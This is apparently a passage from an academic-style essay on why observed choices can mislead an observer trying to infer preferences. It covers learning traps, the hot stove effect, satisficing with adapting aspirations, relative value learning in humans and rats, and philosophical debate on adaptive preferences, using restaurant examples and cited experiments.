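Suppose the newcomer knows that dinner at a certain café is always worth 0.5 to her. Dinner at a new fish restaurant is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.7. She tries the fish restaurant once, and from then on goes wherever her own average is higher, choosing fish if the averages are equal. There is a 30% chance that her first fish dinner is worth 0. If it is, her average for the restaurant is 0 and she never returns, because eating at the café doesn't change that average.

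Even after a good first dinner, she will give up if bad dinners ever outnumber good ones. That eventually happens to another 13% of people who follow this rule. In all, 43% of them end up at the café for good and lose an average of 0.2 per evening.

Two observers have seen her eat one fish dinner followed by 99 at the café. The first assumes that she is a settled Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5, and infers that the café is better by (ln 99) / 5, or 0.92, when it is actually worse by 0.2. The café is worth 0.5 and no restaurant is worth less than 0, so the café could not be better by more than 0.5. After 999 café dinners, the observer's estimate would be 1.38.

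The second observer knows her rule but not the chance p of a good fish dinner, and starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. She didn't go back, so the first dinner must have been bad. A bad dinner has probability 1 − p, which makes the observer's new probability density 2(1 − p). The fish restaurant is better if p is above 0.5, and the probability of that is

∫ 2(1 − p) dp from 0.5 to 1 = 0.25.

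It is still 25% after 10,000 evenings at the café. Once she has given up on the fish, under her rule she goes to the café every evening whatever p is, so her later choices contain no information about p. The first observer counts each one as more evidence that she dislikes the fish and grows more confident in a wrong answer.

Watching many people helps more than watching one person for longer, if they all share the same tastes and follow this rule. If p is above 0.5, the share who stay with the fish for good is (2p − 1)/p, which is a third when p = 0.6. If p is 0.5 or less, everyone eventually leaves. An observer who finds a lasting group of fish eaters can therefore infer that the fish restaurant is better, even if most people avoid it.

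### Perfect planners stall too

Even an agent that plans optimally can stop trying a better option. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn about it only by trying different prices. After a run of bad luck, the seller's optimal policy can be to stop experimenting. The seller may then charge the wrong price for good and never find out. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

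The same can happen to a newcomer who plans perfectly, starts out thinking every value of p equally likely, and discounts each evening of delay by γ = 0.9. Eating at the café every evening is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to her. If her first two fish dinners are bad, she puts the chance of a good one at 1/4. Even if a third dinner would reveal p exactly, which no real dinner could, trying it would be worth only 0.25 for the dinner itself plus 9 × 0.516 = 4.64 for the evenings afterwards, where 0.516 is the average value per evening of whichever restaurant proves better. The total of 4.89 is less than 5, so she is right to stop. If p is really 0.7, the first two dinners are both bad 9% of the time, so at least 9% of perfect planners stop going to the better restaurant.

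A more patient planner would try the fish more often before giving up. But this woman made no mistake given what she knew, even though she settled on a different choice from the one she would make if she knew p. So even if an agent is rational, we can't assume that her routine shows what she prefers.

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

The newcomer goes back to restaurants she overrates and discovers her mistake, but she stays away from those she underrates, so those errors remain. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which once sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one.

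*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the effect occurs even if a bad impression only makes her visit the restaurant less often. In its example, payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples an option twice, then ten more times if her average is positive but only once more if it is negative. An initial average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or 0.17, because ten new payoffs dilute it, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% end up below zero.

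The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so learners underrate the most variable options by the largest amounts, though not more often. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. Learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly are right on average, but Denrell shows that in a standard case more than half of them still end up too pessimistic, balanced by a minority whose estimates are well above the average.

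An observer therefore can't expect the mistakes of different learners to cancel out. Online reviews have the same problem. Customers avoid poorly reviewed products, so an undeserved bad rating lasts longer than an undeserved good one.

### Learning traps in people

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term *learning trap* for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. Researchers disagree about how readily people fall into the simplest trap, where one risky option gives a bad first result. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) say the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

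The evidence is stronger for traps in which people generalize too far. In the 2015 experiment, 101 people played beekeepers who decided whether to harvest honey from hives. The bees differed in four features, including number of legs and body pattern. Bees with a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes, were dangerous. Someone stung by one of these might decide that all six-legged bees are dangerous, avoid them, and never discover that the spotted ones are harmless.

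The researchers varied what people learned about the hives they avoided. The first group learned about a hive only if they harvested it, while the second also learned what the avoided hives would have brought. After 64 decisions, everyone took a test without feedback. The first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. Of all the hives, 25% were dangerous. On average, the first group estimated 35.8% and the second 28.2%, though the difference between these estimates was only marginally significant.

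The 2018 experiments used a similar task. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of the people who saw only the outcomes of their own harvests learned the full rule, whereas most of those who saw every outcome did. *The limits of learning*, an entry in FORRT's public catalogue of replications, lists two successful repeats. In one, from 2023, the effect was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 originally.

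Li and colleagues ran the task with 215 people and 128 learning trials. When most bees were harmless and people saw only the outcomes of their own harvests, 39.1% were still following a one-feature rule at the end. This was much rarer when most bees were dangerous and each sting cost little. The researchers suggest that losses make people pay more attention. But in that version, a one-feature rule also led people to harvest from dangerous hives, where getting stung could reveal their mistake. When most bees were harmless, the rule only made people miss honey, which they had no way of noticing.

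Early chance events can decide who gets trapped. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) varied the order in which 456 people saw their first 24 bees. In the misleading order, people met the dangerous bees before they had met every harmless kind, so a single feature seemed to predict danger. The table gives the share of people who followed a one-feature rule in the final test, after 96 learning trials.

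| Order of the first 24 bees | Saw outcomes only after harvesting | Saw all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| Misleading | 42.7% | 8.0% |
| Every harmless kind first | 28.9% | 3.7% |

An observer who saw only the final choices might infer that the trapped players dislike six-legged bees, because they consistently avoid them. But players earned a point for every harmless bee, however many legs it had, and the trapped players earned less than those who learned the full rule.

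Age may also matter. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned the task's true structure better.

False beliefs don't always last. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The first 16 draws were 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, which led many people to think that the contents differed. They then made 84 choices of their own. The false belief faded when they were trying to win money, and it almost disappeared when they were trying to avoid losses that were common. When losses were rare, people were seldom disappointed by one bag and so had little reason to try the other. At the end they still believed that the bags differed by 7 percentage points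 on average, compared with 9 before they began choosing.

### Guarantees that leave stalled learners out

The newcomer who gives up on the fish after one dinner loses 0.2 every evening, so her regret grows in proportion to time and she is not a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also require their Boltzmann learner's estimates to converge to the true values, but her estimate of the fish restaurant stays 0.7 too low permanently, so neither of their guarantees covers her. They also assume that an option gives the same reward every time, in which case she would have learned the restaurant's value from one dinner.

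A Boltzmann learner with β = 5 would rarely get stuck like this. Even if she thought the fish worthless, she would eat it on 7.6% of evenings, and would avoid it for 99 evenings in a row only about once in 2,500 cases. An observer who knows the range of possible rewards could therefore treat such a long run as a sign that the Boltzmann model is wrong.

The learners that Guo and colleagues study take longer to give up on an option. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 planned rounds, a learner who uses successive elimination tries every option at least 74 times before dropping any. For a woman who stopped after one visit, the formula would give a gap of 8.6, when the largest possible gap is 1. The bound that Kong and colleagues prove for later choices doesn't apply to a learner who has stopped trying the better option, because it requires the learner to be right more than half the time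 and this learner is always wrong.

Petriconi and colleagues try to infer only the learner's beliefs. Their method needs rounds in which she might choose either option, so an observer can't recover even those beliefs once she has settled on one.

### Telling a stalled agent from a contented one

Her early choices can help if the observer has kept them. Suppose another woman eats at the fish restaurant 20 times before she starts choosing by her averages, and then settles on the café. The probability that the fish restaurant is better is about 7%, compared with 25% for the woman who went once. Their later choices are identical, so an observer who discarded the early choices would have to treat the two women alike.

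An observer can learn more from one forced trial than from years of routine choices. Suppose the café closes for one evening, and the woman who has had one bad fish dinner has to eat fish again. If she goes back to the fish restaurant the next evening, the second dinner must have been good, and the observer's probability that the fish restaurant is better rises from 25% to 50%. If she returns to the café, that probability falls to 12.5%. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the helper relies on repeated trials of this kind.

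A strike on the London Underground forced many commuters to try new routes. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) estimates that a significant fraction of commuters had not been using their best route. Some kept using a new route even after their old one was available again. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that these commuters had been misinformed. Larcom and colleagues doubt that the effort of searching for a better route alone explains their earlier habits. An observer inferring preferences from years of travel records would have wrongly concluded that these commuters preferred their old routes.

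If no strike forces the agent to try the other option, the observer can pay her to try it. The woman who thinks the fish is worthless needs a voucher worth 0.5 to go to the fish restaurant. After one good dinner there, her averages for the two restaurants are equal and she no longer needs a voucher. Someone who knows both restaurants well and slightly prefers the café will need the same small voucher every time. The voucher an agent needs before a trial measures how much better she believes the café is, and a change in that amount afterwards suggests that she was still learning.

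Telling her about the restaurant is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. If she changes her mind, she was probably misinformed. If she doesn't, she may be content, or she may not have taken in what she was told. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) describes trapped learners who watched a partner follow the best rule. This helped a significant number, but most stayed trapped, largely because they couldn't work out the rule from the partner's choices. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports two small experiments, with 20 people each, in which people tended to disregard new evidence that they had chosen wrongly.

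The observer can also ask how often she has been to the fish restaurant and how likely she thinks a good dinner is. If she has been only once and it was awful, she has much less to go on than if she has been dozens of times. In the experiments above, researchers found the false beliefs about hives and bags by asking directly, but they could tell the beliefs were false only because they knew the truth. Her answers can show what she believes and how little experience she has, but she can't report how good the fish would have been.

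An observer can read and change the beliefs of some software agents. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes AI agents that learn by writing notes in memory files. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and after the researchers erased the belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The agent had been throwing blocks because of a mistaken note, not because it preferred throwing.

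### When avoiding the risk is the preference

Someone who avoids the fish restaurant may dislike the risk of a bad dinner. Suppose the figures 0, 0.5 and 1 measured only the quality of the food. A woman who hates bad dinners might rate her enjoyment of a dependable café meal at 0.8, on a scale where a bad fish dinner is 0 and a good one is 1. She would then be right to choose the café, because 0.8 is higher than the fish restaurant's average of 0.7. In the worked example, the figures already measure her enjoyment, including any dislike of risk, so she would want to go back to the fish restaurant if she knew the odds. But an observer who sees only where she eats doesn't know these figures.

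Denrell and March explore how learning from experience could explain why people and organizations often seem to avoid risk and resist change. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to character. The newcomer in the worked example compares averages and doesn't care about risk, yet 43% of people like her end up avoiding the riskier restaurant. If every fish dinner were worth exactly 0.7, none of them would avoid it.

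The observer could separate the two explanations by offering her a choice between a certain dinner at the café and a gamble with a stated 70% chance of a good fish dinner and a 30% chance of a bad one. If she takes the gamble but still avoids the fish restaurant, she probably misjudges the restaurant's odds. If she turns the gamble down, her dislike of risk may be enough to explain her routine. The test is imperfect because people may treat odds they read about differently from odds they have experienced.

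In the bee experiments, a preference for safety can't easily explain the whole result. Showing people the outcomes they had missed didn't change the rewards, but under the random order it cut the share who were trapped from 21.3% to 5.3%. Some people may still have disliked the risk of testing a bee they thought was dangerous, since a sting lost them three points and honey earned only one. But with 16 more bees of that kind to come, a test would have gained points on average for anyone who thought there was at least a one-in-five chance that the kind was harmless.

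Reluctance to experiment can also be a real preference. The perfect planner who stopped after two bad dinners cared more about the next few evenings than about what she might enjoy much later. A friend who made her keep trying the fish would overrule that preference. If the friend had eaten there often, they could tell her the odds instead, and she could decide again without risking more bad dinners to learn them.

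## When the agent's idea of a good enough outcome has adapted

People also stop looking for something better when they think what they have is good enough, and their idea of good enough can change. Suppose the newcomer has moved from a city where dinners were worth 10 to her, and the canteen near her new flat gives her dinners worth 2. At first she is disappointed and looks for somewhere better. A month later, she eats at the canteen every evening and has stopped looking, because her standard has fallen to what the canteen offers. Unlike the woman who gave up on fish after one bad dinner, she need not have a false belief about any other restaurant.

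### Good enough instead of best

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*. A satisficer has an *aspiration level*, the payoff she counts as good enough. She searches while her payoff is below it and stays put once her payoff reaches it. She doesn't have to compare all the options or even know what they are. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, suppose that people either inherit their aspirations from the society around them or slowly adjust them to their own experience. A simple rule for the adjustment is

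L(t + 1) = L(t) + λ(payoff − L(t)),

where L(t) is the aspiration level after t rounds and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it follows experience. Each round closes a fraction λ of the gap between the two.

With λ = 0.2, the canteen starts 8 below the newcomer's standard and is 8 × 0.8ᵗ below it after t dinners. Suppose she keeps looking until the canteen is within 0.1 of her standard, and moves only to a place that meets her standard in full. She then hears of a restaurant where dinners are certain to be worth 6.

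| Canteen dinners so far | Her standard | Is she looking? | Does the restaurant meet her standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 2.1 | No | Yes |

After three dinners at the canteen, she turns down the restaurant, although it is three times as good, because she is waiting for something closer to what she had before. After ten, she would switch to it at once. After twenty, it would far exceed her standard, but she has stopped looking for alternatives and may never hear of it.

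Her reward function is the same in every row. An observer who treats each choice as a comparison between the two places would infer from her choice after three dinners that she prefers the canteen, and from her choice after ten that she prefers the restaurant. If the observer started watching after 20 dinners, her routine would again look like a preference for the canteen. Her staying there shows only that the canteen meets her current standard, not how it compares with places she isn't considering.

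### What the timing reveals

An observer who knows how her standard moves can learn more from when she makes a choice than from the choice itself. Suppose she turns down a second restaurant after three canteen dinners and accepts it after four. The fourth dinner lowered her standard from 6.10 to 5.28, so a dinner at the second restaurant must be worth between 5.28 and 6.10 to her. To calculate this range, the observer must know her original standard, the value of the canteen and λ.

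The length of her search is also informative. In the method of Guo and colleagues, long exploration by a bandit learner suggests that the options are close in value, but a long search by a satisficer who finds nothing better suggests that her payoff was far below what she was used to. If she stops looking after exactly 20 dinners and λ is 0.2, the canteen must have started between 6.9 and 8.7 below her standard. An observer who wrongly assumed that λ was 0.1 would estimate the original shortfall at only about 0.8.

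Even with the right λ, the observer can infer only the shortfall from her search. A woman who was used to dinners worth 14 and now gets 6 would search for just as long as one who was used to 10 and now gets 2. To separate these cases, the observer needs evidence from before the move, such as where she used to eat.

Making her try the restaurant is less straightforward than it was for someone with a false belief, because the trial changes her standard as well as testing it. After 20 canteen dinners, three evenings at the restaurant would raise her standard from 2.1 to 4.0. She would then start searching again, because the canteen would be 2 below her standard. The observer would learn that she can be dissatisfied with the canteen, but not that she was dissatisfied before the trial.

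### Settling on an inferior action

In economists' models, agents like this can settle on an action that gives them less than another available action would. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) studied two satisficers who repeatedly play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting then gives a player more whatever the other does.

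Players in the model change their action only if their last payoff fell below their aspiration, and the chance of a change depends on the shortfall. Their aspirations follow their payoffs, with occasional random disturbances. Ray and colleagues prove that if aspirations move slowly enough and disturbances are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time. Players who have come to expect about 3 are satisfied with a payoff of 3, so neither looks for the 4 that defecting would bring. An observer who assumed that each player always gives the best reply would have to conclude, wrongly, that they enjoy cooperating or care about each other. Each player alone does worse by cooperating, though both do better than if they had both defected.

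*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) analyses a single decision-maker whose aspiration adjusts with experience. This adjustment can improve her results in the long run. If her aspiration stayed at 10 in a town where the best restaurant is worth 6, she would be dissatisfied even there and keep switching restaurants. However, the paper also finds that the adjustment leads to *probability matching*, which means choosing options roughly in proportion to how often they turn out well.

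For example, suppose exactly one of two restaurants is good on any evening, and 70% of the time it is the noodle bar. Someone who always went to the noodle bar would have a good dinner on 70% of evenings. Someone who matches goes there only 70% of the time and has a good dinner on 58% of evenings. With β = 5, the Boltzmann formula would put the difference between the restaurants at 0.17, when it is really 0.4. Observing more evenings would not correct the estimate, because matching is her settled behavior.

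### How people learn relative values

Aspirations may also affect how people record an outcome. According to *Aspiration Levels and Exploration Exploitation*, Simon argued in 1955 that aspirations have an encoding function. If so, what a person learns about an option depends on what she was comparing it with at the time.

In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015), Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues tested this with 28 people in a brain scanner. In each session, people chose between abstract symbols that always appeared in the same four pairs. Two pairs offered a chance to win €0.50, with a probability of 75% for one symbol and 25% for the other. The other two pairs carried a risk of losing €0.50, with the same probabilities. For one pair of each kind, people also saw the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen. Each pair appeared 24 times. After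 the last session, people chose between all possible pairs of that session's eight symbols, including new pairs. They got no feedback and no money for these choices.

The table gives results for the pairs where people saw both outcomes. The last column shows how often people chose each symbol, as a share of all its comparisons in the later test.

| Symbol | Average outcome | Chosen while learning | Chosen in the later test |
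|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 cents | 83% | 83% |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 cents | 17% | 40% |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 cents | 86% | 61% |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 cents | 14% | 17% |

In the later test, people more often chose a symbol that lost money on average than one that made money. The losing symbol had been the better one in its pair, and the winning symbol had been the worse one in its own.

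Palminteri and colleagues explain this with a model in which people learn a value V for each pair as well as a value Q for each symbol. After an outcome, the value of the symbol changes by

α(payoff − V − Q),

where α is a learning rate. V follows the pair's average outcome in the same way as the newcomer's standard follows her dinners, with an average rate of about 0.33. In the losing pairs the average outcome is −25 cents, so losing nothing counts as a gain of 25 cents. Fully relative values would be +12.5 cents for the better losing symbol and −12.5 for the worse winning one, exactly the reverse of their true averages. The values that the researchers estimated were +4.9 and −4.8 cents. When people saw only the outcome of their own choice, they had less information about the average of each pair, and the reversal didn't appear. They then chose the winning symbol 51% of the time and the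 losing one 45%.

An observer who watched only the learning phase could correctly infer which symbol was better in each pair, and that the gap was about the same in both pairs. The observer could not compare symbols from different pairs, because adding a constant to both symbols in a pair would not change anyone's choices. The estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use sets the average for each set of options to zero. Applied to each pair separately, it would give the better losing symbol +0.9/β and the worse winning one −0.8/β. These values would correctly predict the order of people's later choices, but they would be wrong about which symbol earns more. An observer who knew the payoffs and assumed that people had learned them would wrongly predict that people would choose the winning symbol.

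The later choices are also misleading if the observer treats them as settled preferences, because the observer would then conclude that people prefer losing 12.5 cents to winning 12.5 cents.

### Small wins and easy lessons

The size of the payoffs can lead to the same kind of reversal. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 60 people altogether, that used pairs of symbols with outcomes of either €1 or 10 cents. On average, the better symbol in a 10-cent pair earned 7.5 cents, and the worse symbol in a €1 pair earned 25 cents. In a later test, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time and the 25-cent symbol 41%.

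The best-fitting model gives a weight of ω to a relative reward, which is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse, and a weight of 1 − ω to the actual amount in euros. The better 10-cent symbol is then worth 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), and the worse €1 symbol is worth 0.25 for any ω. The 10-cent symbol is worth more once ω is above 0.26, so even a fairly small relative component is enough to mislead an observer.

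Relative learning also undermines the assumption that agents make large mistakes less often than small ones, which the Boltzmann formula relies on to infer the strength of a preference. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, found that 50 people chose correctly about equally often whether the possible outcomes were far apart or close together. An observer using the formula would infer equally strong preferences in both cases. The effect was only partial in the 2018 experiments, where people chose correctly somewhat more often when €1 was at stake than when 10 cents was.

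*The construction and deconstruction of sub-optimal preferences through range-adapting reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2020) reports that, in a large sample, making the learning task easier increased the errors people made when they later met the options in new combinations. The researchers' laboratory, LNC2, describes recording outcomes as "win" or "lose" as a shortcut that helps people decide better and faster in the task at hand. A consistent record of correct choices may therefore be a poor guide for an observer predicting what the same people will choose from a different set of options.

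### Rats, memories and feedback

Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, found that both species learn the value of outcomes relative to a reference point. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, compares this to remembering the best dish of a mediocre meal more fondly than an equally good dish that was the worst of an outstanding meal.

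In one experiment, symbol A always won and appeared with B, which won 62.5% of the time. Symbol C won 37.5% of the time and appeared with D, which never won. When 24 people first chose between B and C, they picked B, the better one, only 27% of the time, according to the study's *Supplemental Tables*. Rats picked it 33% of the time in their first session. Both then saw the outcomes of their choices and improved, though people picked B only 46% of the time over all ten trials.

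After people had seen further outcomes for both B and C, the researchers asked them how often each symbol had won. B won 25 percentage points more often than C, but people underestimated B relative to C by 27 points, so they remembered the two as about equal. Asking people what an option is worth therefore won't necessarily correct the error in their choices.

An observer can still learn from what people choose after their options improve. The choices they make just after the change are the most likely to reflect comparisons with their old options. Their later choices are better evidence if they can see how the new ones turn out.

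### Relative values, goals or repetition

Researchers disagree about why people behave this way. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people reward themselves for picking the best option available. The 75 people in their experiment showed the familiar pattern, choosing correctly 73% of the time while learning but only 40% of the time when the better option from a losing pair was set against the worse option from a winning pair. In their model, this internal reward had an average weight of 0.46, and the actual payoff had the rest. A model of relative values also described the choices adequately. If Molinaro and Collins are right, people wanted to be correct, and an observer who counts only points or money leaves out part of the reward.

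In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) argue that people mostly repeat what they have chosen before. They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier data sets, including those from 2018. In some of the new tasks, two symbols each won about 70% of the time, but one had been paired with a much worse alternative. People could more easily tell that this symbol was the better one in its pair, so they chose it more often. When they had to choose between the two 70% symbols, 73% of people picked it. In another task, people saw that symbol's pair only 30 times and the other symbol's pair 50 times. The preference reversed, and only 29% picked the symbol that had been paired with the much worse alternative.

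Their model adds a bonus for repetition to each option's learned value, much like the habit that Collins found in other learning tasks. It outperformed the models of relative value they tested. Relative values alone can't easily explain the result with unequal practice, but people who see a pair more often also get more evidence about it.

Further experiments in *Supplemental Tables* suggest that repeated choice explains at most part of the effect. In these, 144 people learned mainly by clicking on one symbol at a time, so they saw each symbol equally often and made few choices between them. When B and C were equally good, people still picked B only 24% of the time at first. But when B was better, they picked it 51% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary learning. Less repetition may explain this difference, although these participants also found the task boring and learned less well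 in two of the three experiments.

The information an observer needs to correct for the bias depends on what causes it. If people learn relative values, the observer needs to know what else was available when they learned about an option. If they repeat past choices, the observer needs to know how often they chose the option. A record of the newcomer's dinners normally shows only how often the newcomer chose each option.

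### Whether contentment shows that someone is doing well

So far, we have assumed that canteen dinners are worth 2 to the newcomer whatever her standard, but her standard may also change how much she enjoys them. The brain scans by Palminteri and colleagues are at least consistent with this. When people saw both outcomes, the ventral striatum, a region that usually responds to rewards, also responded when they avoided a loss.

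Suppose her satisfaction with a dinner is its payoff minus her current standard. Her first canteen dinner then gives her −8, and by the twentieth evening she hardly minds the canteen. If she now moves to the restaurant, her first dinner there gives her +3.9, but the pleasure fades as her standard rises. Under the aspiration rule,

payoff − L(t) = [L(t + 1) − L(t)] / λ.

Her total satisfaction over any period therefore equals the rise in her standard divided by λ. Moving to the restaurant brings her about 19.5 in total, however long she stays. On the fixed scale, the move is worth 4 every evening, or 400 after a hundred evenings.

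Her choice between the two places on a given evening can't show which measure is right, because subtracting the same standard from both doesn't change the difference between them. To say how much better off she would be at the restaurant, the observer needs some view of what makes a life go well.

Philosophers debate this under the name *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster objects that being unable to reach the grapes changed what the fox wanted without his noticing, so the fox's contentment is a poor reason to think that he loses nothing by going without. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's own desires, as a person might by learning to enjoy a simpler life.

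An observer who accepts this needs to know how the newcomer came to be content. A record from before she moved is more useful than many more months of observing her at the canteen, because it can show that she stopped wanting better dinners only when she couldn't get them. The observer also needs to know whether she would want them again if they became available.

Amartya Sen's objection applies even if nobody knows the history. Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what seems possible, so measures of satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. He cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier. He proposed looking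 instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well nourished and can read.

Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, including health, education and control over one's surroundings. Her *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and showed no anger about their situation until a government programme told them about it. On this view, the observer should check whether the canteen provides a healthy diet before giving much weight to the newcomer's contentment. The standard for this judgement comes from outside her behaviour and is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer cannot avoid.

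Other philosophers think this gives too little weight to what people say about their own lives. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that a preference produced by limited options can still be worth pursuing, as long as the person endorses it on reflection. Surroundings shape everyone's tastes, including those of a woman who was used to dinners worth 10. Elizabeth Barnes made a related argument about disability in the same year. Many disabled people say their lives are good, and Barnes warns against dismissing this as mere adaptation just because others would not want to be disabled.

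An observer who takes this side should make sure the newcomer knows about the restaurant, then ask whether she endorses her lower standard. If she says she has come to care less about food and is glad of it, the observer should count the canteen as good enough for her. The experiments with symbols are a reason for caution, because people can misremember what their options were worth even after new experience with them. But misjudging how often a symbol wins is different from having a considered view about how much winning matters.

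In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), Harriet Baber disputes that many of these cases involve adapted preferences. Baber argues that people who accept poor conditions have often not come to prefer them, but are making the best of what is available and would take something better if they could get it. If so, an observer would be wrong to treat their choice among a few options as a judgement about the options they didn't have.

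Offering the newcomer the restaurant would help test Baber's account. It would also show her what else she could have, and she could hardly endorse the canteen on reflection without knowing that. The two sides might still disagree if she tried the restaurant and went back to the canteen. Bruckner's approach would favour respecting an informed choice that she endorses, while on Nussbaum's it would still matter whether the canteen leaves her malnourished. The offer should also last, because if the restaurant closed after three dinners, her higher standard would leave her dissatisfied with the canteen for about two weeks.
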